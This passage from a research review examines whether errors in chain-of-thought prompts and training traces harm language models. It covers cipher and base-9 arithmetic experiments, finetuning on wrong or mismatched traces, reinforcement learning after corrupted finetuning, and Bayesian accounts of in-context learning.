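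Another experiment suggests why models can tolerate scattered errors. Ye and colleagues gave the original GPT-3 four demonstrations of the last-letters task. It scored 16.0% when all four left out the individual letters, and 49.5% when all four left out the step that joins them. With two of each kind, it scored 56.5%, close to the 59.0% it achieved with complete rationales. The model combined the intact parts of different demonstrations. These demonstrations had missing steps rather than errors, but the same mechanism would let a model work around errors that fall in different places, though not a fault that every demonstration shares.

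### Random and systematic errors in a cipher

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) compared random errors with systematic ones. The task was to decode words written in a shift cipher, where each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet (13 in rot-13). The prompt described the cipher and gave one demonstration, which decoded "fgnl" letter by letter into "stay".

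The demonstration with random errors replaced the decoded letters with arbitrary ones, so the steps spelled "wabi" but the final answer was still "stay". The demonstration with systematic errors shifted every letter by 14 places, although the description still said rot-13. GPT-4's accuracy stayed about the same in both cases.

GPT-4 clearly didn't adopt the systematic error. If it had shifted by 14, it would have got nearly every word wrong. But the error was unlikely to mislead it, because the written description contradicted the demonstration and GPT-4 was already unusually accurate at rot-13, the most common shift on the internet. A model may still adopt a systematic error when several demonstrations share it and nothing in the prompt contradicts them, as with the misread potato problems in Auto-CoT's experiments.

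The random version also breaks rationale-answer consistency, because "wabi" doesn't match "stay", and that kind of mismatch had ruined text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith. But GPT-4 is a stronger model, and its prompt explained in words how to decode the text and where to write the result. When a prompt explains the task fully, the demonstration can help or hurt less.

The cipher experiments test separately whether GPT-4 needs written steps and whether it needs correct examples. Without steps, GPT-4 decoded almost nothing at most shifts, and with them it averaged 32%. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to write an asterisk for each letter and decode silently, accuracy fell to roughly the level without steps. So GPT-4 had to write the letters down, but the letters in the demonstration didn't have to be correct.

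However, final accuracy is a rather crude measure here. With the correct rot-13 prompt, GPT-4 decoded 70 of 100 common words correctly, but in 55 of those 70 cases its steps had spelled something else. It apparently corrected the result to a likely word. A bad demonstration could therefore make the steps worse without lowering the score much.

### Extra steps in unfamiliar arithmetic

The strongest evidence that incorrect steps can do harm comes from Zhou, Tao and colleagues' *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024). They kept the complete, correct rationale and the right answer in each of three demonstrations and inserted extra sentences between the steps.

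One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 86 and 57, the correct rationale adds 6 and 7 to get 13 in base 10, which is one nine and 4, so it writes 4 and carries 1. The next column is 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, or one nine and 5, so the answer is 154. The researchers inserted misleading steps such as 13 + 8 = 21, which no later step uses. In other prompts, they inserted irrelevant facts, such as that the Earth has five oceans. A base-9 rationale had eight steps, and they added two, four or six more.

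The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 with the smallest and largest amounts of added material. In the command task, the model translates instructions such as "turn around right" into a sequence of actions. In the family task, it works out how two family members are related.

| Task | Clean rationales | Irrelevant facts added | Misleading steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 46.4% | 39.3% to 26.6% | 23.2% to 6.0% |
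| Base-11 addition | 23.9% | 19.1% to 10.7% | 14.0% to 3.6% |
| Commands | 32.7% | 28.1% to 23.0% | 29.1% to 22.7% |
| Family relations | 45.7% | 44.3% to 41.4% | 36.7% to 28.3% |

Adding two misleading steps to each demonstration halved the base-9 score, and adding six reduced it to nearly zero, even though the prompt still contained all the valid reasoning. On GSM8K, by contrast, text-davinci-002 kept about three-quarters of its gain from rationales even when they contained hardly any valid reasoning.

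The most likely explanation is prior knowledge, as Wang and colleagues had suspected. The model's training data contained far less base-9 addition than ordinary word problems, so it relies on the demonstrations and can't easily leave out their irrelevant steps. Repetition could also contribute, since all three demonstrations interrupt their working with stray sums and the model may copy this pattern.

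These results also count against the view that relevance always matters more than correctness. The misleading steps concern the digits in the question, while the text about oceans is unrelated to it. Yet the misleading steps did more damage than the text about oceans in both kinds of addition and in the family task, and about the same amount in the command task.

Sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised the base-9 score to 61.5% with clean rationales, but the score was still only 7.5% with the most misleading steps. The misleading demonstrations probably led the model to the same sorts of error each time, which voting can't remove.

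### Wrong rationales next to correct ones

Zhou and colleagues found that a single clean demonstration did help. In their method, the model rewrites each noisy rationale by comparing it with the clean one, and a selection step picks the best rewrites. The model then answers the test question several times with the repaired demonstrations, and the method takes the most common answer. This improved accuracy by an average of 17.8% over the unaided model. The method needs someone to supply a rationale known to be correct, which Auto-CoT was meant to avoid.

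*Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* deliberately includes an invalid rationale alongside a valid one in each demonstration, and labels them so that the model can see what to avoid as well as what to do. The idea comes from training methods in which models learn from good and bad examples together. The other prompts in this section don't warn the model that a rationale is wrong. If a contrastive prompt helps, that isn't evidence that correctness is unimportant, because the contrast can only be useful to a model that responds to the difference between the two rationales.

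### The errors side by side

The table includes the score with bare answers where the study measured it, because a task the model can do without a rationale is a poor test of whether the rationale must be correct. The newest model in the table is the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Kind of error | Study | Model | Task | Change in accuracy | Did the task need a rationale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
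| Wrong answers in half the demonstrations, varied questions | Zhang and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | No significant fall | Yes (33.8% without) |
| Wrong answers, questions from the test question's cluster | Zhang and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | Larger fall | Yes |
| Shuffled questions | Zhang and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 91.7% → 73.8% | Yes |
| Shuffled rationales | Zhang and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 91.7% → 43.8% | Yes |
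| Shuffled answers | Zhang and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 91.7% → 17.0% | Yes |
| Invalid steps, right answers | Wang and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 48.5% → 39.5% | Yes (15.4% without) |
| Invalid steps, right answers | Schaeffer and colleagues | Codex | BIG-Bench Hard | Small average fall | On average, but not on every task |
| False equations | Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh | PaLM-62B | GSM8K | 27.4% → 24.4% | Yes (10.1% without) |
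| Wrong sport | Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh | PaLM-62B | Sports | 93.7% → 46.0% | Partly (71.1% without) |
| Mismatched names and objects | Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh | PaLM-62B | GSM8K | 27.4% → 16.6% | Yes (10.1% without) |
| Wrong values and answers | Ye and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 57.5% → 16.5% | Yes (26.5% without) |
| Wrong values and answers | Ye and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | Last letters | 100% → 99.5% | Yes (16.0% without) |
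| Earlier values missing | Ye and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 57.5% → 29.5% | Yes (26.5% without) |
| Random letters, right answer | Prabhakar and colleagues | GPT-4 | Rot-13 cipher | About the same | Yes, at most shifts |
| Wrong shift throughout | Prabhakar and colleagues | GPT-4 | Rot-13 cipher | About the same | Yes, at most shifts |
| Six irrelevant facts added | Zhou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Base-9 addition | 46.4% → 26.6% | Unclear |
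| Six misleading steps added | Zhou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Base-9 addition | 46.4% → 6.0% | Unclear |

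## Training models on wrong reasoning

Finetuning is a harder test than prompting of whether wrong reasoning does damage, because the weights change and the model could learn the errors themselves. For a question *x* and a training text *y*₁ … *y*ₜ (the trace and its answer), finetuning adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Each term in the sum measures how unlikely the next token was under the model, regardless of whether the token is true. If a trace claims that 24 − 9 = 16, training makes 16 more probable at that point, just as it would make 15 more probable if the trace were correct. A model that imitated wrong traces perfectly would therefore reason wrongly.

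In several experiments, models improved after training on wrong traces. One possible reason is that a trace with a wrong answer still contains many right steps, and the model may learn from these. If so, adding errors should make traces less useful. Another is that the traces match the model's own style, which makes them easy to learn from. In that case, rewording a correct solution in the model's style should help even though its content stays the same. A third is that the content of a trace hardly matters, which would mean that a trace about a different problem should work as well as one about the problem being asked.

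### Long traces with wrong answers

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, on 4,618 mathematics traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. These traces are long and include checks, dead ends and fresh starts. The researchers also trained models on traces they had damaged in various ways, and tested each one on four sets of competition problems.

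| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 84.8% | 16.7% | 67.5% | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| Correct | 89.2% | 40.0% | 77.5% | 58.5% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6% | 30.0% | 77.5% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6% | 30.0% | 77.5% | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 5.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
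| Reasoning keywords removed | 86.6% | 33.3% | 77.5% | 54.4% | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8% | 23.3% | 70.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 79.2% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% | 49.5% |
| All steps from other problems | 77.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 41.1% | 44.5% |

(The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Training on traces that all ended in wrong answers produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement that correct traces did. The average score was 3.2 points lower, and 2.5 of those points came from AIME, where the model solved three fewer of the 30 problems and which counts as much as any other test in the average. With so few problems involved, the true loss from wrong answers could be close to zero or considerably larger than 3.2 points.

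QwQ's long traces with wrong final answers may also contain pages of sound reasoning before the first error, so this result is compatible with all three explanations.

In the digit experiment, Li and colleagues damaged the steps themselves by replacing digits in correct traces with random ones, which can produce statements like "1 + 1 = 3". A model trained on traces with 70% of the digits replaced still averaged 62.0%, but with all of them replaced, it could solve almost nothing.

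A simple calculation suggests why the collapse is so sudden. A random digit is right one time in ten, so when 70% of digits are replaced, the original digit still appears 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and any particular wrong digit only 7%. The right digit is still the most common, and a model can learn to prefer it. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally common, and the model learns from the traces that numbers are arbitrary. This calculation is simplified, because the model predicts each digit from earlier digits in the trace, which are corrupted too. Content evidently matters a great deal here, but random errors, unlike consistent ones, partly cancel out over thousands of traces.

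### Shuffled, deleted and inserted steps

For the last three rows of the table, another model divided each trace into steps. Li and colleagues then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from correct traces for other problems. They left the worked solution at the end of each trace intact.

Deleting every step still left a correct, explained solution, but the model did worse after training on these solutions than before. Inserting steps from other problems did even more harm, although each step was correct in its original trace, so correct steps are not enough if they don't belong together.

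Sounding like a reasoning model is not enough to improve accuracy either. When the researchers deleted 67% of the steps from the training examples, the trained model used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much, but its average accuracy was 53.5%, about the same as without training. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with such an expression, before there was anything to reconsider. Removing these expressions from the training examples lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

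The paper's subtitle is "Structure, not content, is what matters!", but "structure" here includes logical consistency between steps as well as layout. Shuffling the steps, or putting steps from a combinatorics problem into a geometry solution, breaks that consistency and also makes the reasoning invalid. All the damaged traces still looked like long reasoning, so the experiment is evidence that format in the narrow sense is not sufficient. The subtitle also understates the importance of content, since replacing all the digits did more harm than any other change in the table.

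### Wrong model traces and correct human solutions

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared wrong traces with correct solutions written by people. They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, answer each training question 64 times, and sorted the traces by whether the final answer was right. Then they finetuned smaller models on one kind of trace at a time.

The benchmarks included GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks, and a "wrong" solution there is a program that runs but fails at least one test. The Countdown dataset, in which the model has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target number, has no human solutions. Dashes in the table mark combinations without a reported score.

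| Test | Model trained | Human solutions | Human, paraphrased | Wrong model traces | Right model traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | – | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | – | 59% | 58% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 37% | 32% | 34% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 28% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 45% | 43% | 49% |
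| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 46% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | – | 18% | 34% |

Models scored higher after training on wrong traces than on human solutions in every comparison. On GSM8K, the gap is 11 to 20 points, and both training sets cover the same 594 questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain it. On MATH, the gap is 2 points, or ten problems out of 500, and each score is the model's best test score at any point in training. Human solutions were also a weak baseline on MATH. Finetuning on them brought Gemma-2-2B to 17%, which the model already scored without finetuning when given four demonstrations in the prompt.

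Training on wrong traces worked slightly better than training on right ones on GSM8K, but the two sets weren't matched by question. Gemma-2-27B-IT rarely answered incorrectly, so the wrong traces come from the 594 questions it got wrong, while the right ones are a random sample from a much larger set. The wrong traces may have done better because they covered more instructive questions.

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the style of the traces is close to the model's own distribution, which they measured by the loss at the start of training. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, the loss was 0.86 per token for human solutions and 0.58 for wrong model traces. This means that before this training, the model gave the next token a typical probability of about 42% in a human solution and 56% in a wrong trace.

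The paraphrasing test changes the style while keeping the solutions correct. Gemma-2-27B-IT was told to reword the human solutions without adding detail, and accuracy rose in all five comparisons. For Gemma-2-9B on MATH, the paraphrased solutions beat the correct model-written traces. It is less certain that style caused the improvement. Perplexity, another measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, fell from 3.996 to 3.873, a small change for a gain of 3 to 7 points on MATH. The paraphrases may also have made some steps clearer despite the instructions.

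The second explanation is that traces with wrong answers are partly valid. The researchers read ten such traces from each of two models and found only minor problems in six and seven of them, respectively. Among ten traces with right answers from each model, they found fundamental flaws in four and two. One of these flawed traces answers a problem about a student who must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. It double-counts some cases and reaches the correct total of 9 by luck. Sorting traces by final answer therefore only roughly separates valid from invalid reasoning.

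Chandra and colleagues tested this explanation by having the large model write thoroughly flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixing them into the correct traces.

| Share of flawed traces | Gemma-2-2B on MATH | Loss at start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

This comparison is more informative than comparing wrong traces with human ones, because validity falls while the loss, and so presumably the style, stays about the same. Accuracy fell as validity did, and with only flawed traces the model scored lower than it did with human solutions (17%) and lower than the untrained model did without demonstrations (12%). Content clearly matters for these models, and a familiar style can't make up for reasoning that is wrong throughout. However, the flawed traces all end in wrong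 answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the steps rather than the answers.

Results on Countdown are consistent with this. The same large model wrote both the correct and incorrect traces, so their style should be similar, but training on the correct ones led to accuracy 16 to 20 points higher. A Countdown answer requires an exact sequence of operations, and a model can learn less from a trace that never reaches one than from a mostly sound solution to a word problem.

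### One thousand unfiltered traces against 421 correct ones

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out wrong answers can make training data worse. The researchers mainly wanted to shorten the traces of reasoning models. They finetuned a reasoning model on 1,000 of its own traces, cut to the length that a related non-reasoning model needed as a hint to solve the problem. In a side experiment, they used only the 421 traces with correct answers. The table shows results on AIME25 and HMMT25, two competition sets of 30 problems each.

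| Training | AIME25 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% (22 problems) | 40.0% (12) |
| 1,000 traces, unfiltered | 50.0% (15) | 53.3% (16) |
| 421 traces, correct answers only | 43.3% (13) | 33.3% (10) |

On AIME25, the model solved two more problems after training on the unfiltered set than on the filtered set, but both kinds of training made it much worse than it was before. The gap on HMMT25 is six problems, but it may not be reliable. In the paper's main results, which average sixteen answers per problem, the full method scores 32.7% on HMMT25 with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, apparently the same model. That is slightly below the filtered set's score in the side experiment.

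The two training sets differ in size and variety as well as correctness. The filtered set is less than half as large, which may not matter much, since another model in the same study did about equally well on AIME 2024 whether it was trained on 200 traces or 1,000. But filtering also removed many of the long traces, which tend to belong to hard problems. The standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Fan and colleagues attribute the result to this loss of variety. A fairer test would compare the 421 correct traces with 421 others of similar length and difficulty.

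Replacing the model's own traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, lowered the scores to 43.3% and 26.7%. This fits the idea that a familiar style helps, but the scores come from the same 60 problems.

### Traces from another maze

In all these experiments, the model had already learned to reason from its original training. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Beyond Semantics* by training models from random weights. The models had about 380 million parameters and learned to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

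The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace records each cell that A* adds to the list or finishes exploring, along with the cell's *g* and *h*. Because the format is exact, a program can check every step.

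The researchers trained some models on 500,000 mazes with the correct trace and path for each. For others, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but had a trace from a different maze. They trained a third group on the paths without traces. The table shows how often each model found a legal path to the goal. Wilson's algorithm makes mazes without loops, while the other two methods produce more open, cave-like layouts.

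| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Own trace | Another maze's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Wilson | Drunkard's walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Searchformer-style | Searchformer-style | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Searchformer-style | Drunkard's walk | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on reasoning traces from different mazes did as well as models trained on the right traces, and in some cases far better. They never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were solving. Matching the model's own style can't explain this, because a model with random weights has no style yet. Correct steps, in the usual sense, can't explain it either, because the steps describe a different maze. The result supports the view that the content of the traces hardly matters, at least on this task.

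Even so, the mismatched traces are not empty. They still list neighbouring cells and correct distances, so a model could learn from them how the grid works. The final paths were also correct throughout, unlike the answers in Chandra and colleagues' flawed traces. Perhaps the traces help mainly by giving the model room to compute before it answers. A training run with meaningless filler of the same length would test that. (A row of dots in the demonstrations gave LaMDA no such benefit, but nobody had trained it to use them.)

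Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of mismatched traces, using 50,000 mazes. As the share increased, accuracy first fell, then rose and eventually matched or exceeded the level with correct traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that discusses the same experiments, likewise suggests that the model needs a consistent pattern to fit. Relatedly, a model may rely on its trace when most training traces are relevant, so that the occasional mismatch misleads it, but learn to ignore the trace when most are irrelevant.

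This U-shaped curve contrasts with what Chandra and colleagues found, where accuracy fell steadily and was lowest with only flawed traces. Likely reasons for the difference are wrong final answers, the kind of task, and pretraining, although on pretraining, Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results when they finetuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B on the mazes.

### Reinforcement learning after corrupted training

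Developers often follow finetuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results instead of having it imitate a text. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones in the group more probable. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested whether this undoes the effect of wrong traces. ("SFT" is supervised finetuning.)

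The experiment used OLMo-2-1B, a small model, and GSM8K. To make the errors realistic, the researchers first collected wrong traces from the model and identified six common types of error, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted one error into each correct solution and recalculated everything after it. In one problem, the task is to find the size of a class in which 6 students have both brown eyes and black hair. These 6 are half of the students with brown eyes, who are two-thirds of the class. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 3/2 = 18. The corrupted version multiplies by 2 instead of dividing by 2 in the second step, giving 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

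The researchers varied the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted traces, and whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong. Including the uncorrupted baseline, they had 361 setups. They counted a question as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

After finetuning alone, accuracy fell from 43.61% with correct traces to an average of 13.80% when all were corrupted, a much larger drop than Li and colleagues found with wrong answers. GSM8K solutions have only a few steps, so a single error that carries through to the answer makes much of the trace wrong. A small model may also have less prior knowledge to draw on. An error in the first equation lowered accuracy more than one in the last, as one would expect if models learn from the correct steps in a wrong trace.

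Training on correct traces with wrong answers did the most damage, and training on wrong traces with correct answers did the least. Similarly, in the earlier prompting result, shuffling the answers among demonstrations hurt text-davinci-002 more than shuffling the rationales. This pattern may also help explain why the mismatched maze traces did no harm, since the paths paired with them were always correct.

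GRPO then raised accuracy to about 60% regardless of how many traces had been corrupted. The worst set-up ended only 1.83 points below the one that started from correct traces. But GRPO rewarded correct GSM8K answers, so correctness was still essential, though it entered at a later stage.

It is also unclear whether the model unlearned the bad reasoning, as the title claims. Accuracy depends only on the final answer. In the maze experiments, GRPO raised the accuracy of a model trained on mismatched traces from 83.3% to 99.5%, even though the model never wrote a valid trace. Someone would have to check the reasoning steps to show that the errors were gone.

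Misra and colleagues finetuned the model on just eight three-line examples, each stating a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26 in the required layout. After GRPO, the model reached 69.30%, compared with 60.71% when it was first finetuned on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions and 35.00% with GRPO alone.

However, eight examples with true sums led to only 60.93%. Training on false sums is unlikely to work better than training on true ones, so the gap of more than 8 points probably reflects chance differences between runs. With larger sets of these short examples, both true and false sums led to better results than the GSM8K solutions. Misra and colleagues suspect that long training on detailed solutions limits how much the model can explore during reinforcement learning.

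These short examples contain little besides format, so they support the importance of format in the narrow sense. They may help partly because the scoring counts an answer only if it follows four hash marks at the end. Without any finetuning, the model wrote poorly formatted traces. GRPO alone reached 80.1% when the model had 32 attempts per question instead of two, so the model could often solve the problems but didn't reliably do so in the required form.

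### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment that compares wrong model traces with correct human solutions changes style and validity at once, so it can't show which one matters. Separating them requires training on the same questions with different versions of the solutions. One pair of versions would differ only in wording, another only in whether the steps are valid, and a third only in the final answer. Pairing each question with a trace from another problem, followed by the right answer, would test whether the content of the reasoning matters at all.

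| If this explains the benefit of wrong traces | More errors, same style | New wording, same steps | Trace from another problem, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contain many right steps | Accuracy falls | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| They match the model's style | Little change | Accuracy rises | Little change if the style is the same |
| Their content hardly matters | Little change | Little change | Little change |

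Chandra and colleagues came closest to this design. Their results with mixtures of flawed traces fit the first column for right steps, and their results with paraphrases fit the second column for style, so both right steps and style seem to contribute when a pretrained model learns mathematics. Li and colleagues' results with inserted steps also suggest that content matters. The maze results are what we would expect if content hardly mattered, but they come from a model that started with no knowledge and a task with a rigid trace format.

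The design also needs a version without any trace, because a model can improve just by training on the answers. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, define the value of a set of traces in this way:

value of traces = accuracy after training with traces − accuracy after training without them

The runs with and without traces must use the same questions, answers, number of updates and other settings. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer 34.2% of the time before training, 42.6% after training on its own traces with correct answers, and 56.2% after training on the answers alone. Without the answer-only run, the traces would have looked beneficial. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set of questions that the model had not trained on, training on traces did better than training on answers alone, 52.1% to 47.9%. The two runs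 differed in more than the presence of traces, so this is not yet the strict comparison that the definition requires. Still, the results suggest that even traces in the model's own style, with correct answers, can seem helpful or harmful depending on the test questions.

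## Theories of why wrong demonstrations can still help

A demonstration in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so when a wrong one helps, the model must be drawing on abilities it already has. One explanation is that demonstrations let the model recognise a familiar kind of task. Another is that they get it to write out steps, which gives it more computation before it answers. Neither explains why some errors harm performance much more than others. A small mathematical model from 2024 is an attempt to explain that difference.

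### Recognising a kind of text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the idea that every document has a hidden concept that shapes what comes next. A short biography, for example, goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts text well has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it can recognise the pattern and continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Its prediction is an average over the possible concepts:

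p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

If the examples make one concept far more probable than the others, the model's predictions are almost the same as if it had been given the concept, so it can identify a task without learning a new one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to wrong demonstrations. Before reading any demonstrations, a model assigns a probability of 0.1 that the text is a set of worked solutions. A correct demonstration is 20 times as likely to appear in a set of worked solutions as in other text. A flawed one is only 10 times as likely, because worked solutions are usually right. By Bayes' rule, each correct demonstration multiplies the odds that the text is a set of worked solutions by 20, and each flawed one multiplies them by 10. Two correct demonstrations raise the odds to (0.1/0.9) × 20², or about 44 to 1,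 which is a probability of 98%. Two flawed ones raise them to about 11 to 1, or 92%.

Suppose that the 0.1 includes 0.001 for a rival concept, in which solutions always report the total whatever the question asks. A demonstration that wrongly gives the total is 50 times as likely under this concept as in other text, so each one multiplies the odds of the rival concept relative to ordinary worked solutions by five.

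| Demonstrations | Worked solutions, if all are correct | Worked solutions, if all have different flaws | "Always report the total", if all do so wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 69% | 53% | 3% |
| 2 | 98% | 92% | 19% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 86% |
| 8 | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% | 99.97% |

With eight demonstrations, varied flaws no longer make any difference, because the model recognises worked solutions and solves the new question with methods from its original training. But eight demonstrations with the same flaw are equally strong evidence for the wrong rule, and the model copies it. If only one of the eight wrongly gave the total, and each of the others was a fifth as likely under that rule, the rule's probability would stay below one in a million. This would explain why the model copied a shared misreading in Auto-CoT's experiments but not the varied errors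 in Wang and colleagues' rationales. It also fits the large losses from off-topic demonstrations, which are evidence that the text is of a kind where solutions ignore their questions.

However, the example also predicts that eight invalid rationales would not reduce performance, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a clear loss. Adding a concept such as "solutions by a careless student" would account for some loss, but if we can add concepts freely, the theory could fit almost any result.

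### What the proof assumes

Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the model's predictions become as good as possible if this condition holds for every rival concept:

evidence from each token, summed over one example > penalty for unnatural joins between examples

A prompt that strings examples together is unlike ordinary documents, which don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, and this mismatch makes it harder for a model to infer the task. Longer examples give the model more evidence about the task, from the inputs as well as the answers. This suggests that a rationale of several sentences identifies a task better than a one-word label, even if one of the sentences is false.

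The proof covers text from a simple random process and assumes that the model has learned that process exactly. It also assumes that the right concept was among those in training and that the examples come from it. A wrong demonstration breaks the last assumption, so the proof does not cover the worked example above. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024) summarises a similar result for rationales, in which the model's probabilities approach the true ones exponentially fast as the number of examples grows. That result also assumes that all the examples come from the same true context.

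In Xie and colleagues' small experiments with artificial text, transformers could not pick up concepts that were absent from training. This is consistent with the finding that misleading steps severely hurt GPT-3.5's performance on base-9 addition, a task unfamiliar to the model.

Real models are also not strictly Bayesian, so the Bayesian account is best treated as an approximation. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40% in those experiments, but order would make no difference if the models were simply multiplying odds. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that a model's predictions not drift, on average, as it reads data drawn from those predictions.

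### Recognising a task and learning one

Models can also learn something new from examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated this learning from task recognition on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. A model given random labels can only recognise the task, while one given arbitrary labels, such as 0 for positive and 1 for negative, and no instructions has to learn the mapping from the examples.

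Accuracy with random labels stayed about the same as models grew or read more examples. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat guessing by around 10 points after eight examples with random labels. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose steeply with model size and the number of examples, and the largest models, given 32 examples, did much better with arbitrary labels than with random ones. The accuracy gap between correct and random labels therefore widened as models grew. Min and colleagues had found that random labels lowered accuracy only slightly, but Pan and colleagues point out that most of those earlier experiments used models with up to 13 billion parameters and 16 examples.

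If rationales work the same way, errors should matter little when the model can already do the task and a lot when it has to learn a procedure from the prompt. The results on GSM8K and base-9 addition fit this prediction. The last-letters task is harder to explain, since text-davinci-002 needed rationales but did almost perfectly with ones that named the wrong letters. The model might already have been able to find and join letters but needed a rationale to recognise that the task called for it. Experiments by Pan and colleagues can't settle this because they include no rationales. The researchers also acknowledge that apparent learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps a new pattern onto one it has already learned.

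The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning.

Recognition may also work differently in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating such models, note that good textbooks also contain wrong solutions to illustrate common mistakes. A base model might therefore continue a question with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong, since that would be plausible text. Instruction tuning trains a model to produce successful responses. In Ye and colleagues' GSM8K test, wrong values and answers harmed the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 more than the original GPT-3,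 the opposite of what one would expect if this training helped models resist wrong demonstrations.

*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) extends the recognition idea, arguing that CoT makes a model imitate reasoning patterns from its training, possibly including fallacious ones. This would explain why a model can write sound rationales after unsound demonstrations, since it has seen far more sound arithmetic in training than in the prompt. The theory is less useful for predicting which patterns a given prompt will bring out.

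### More computation from written steps

Recognition explains how a model identifies the task, but not why it then needs to write anything. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before producing the next token. When it writes an intermediate result, it can use that result as input and continue from there. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the network's "effective depth".

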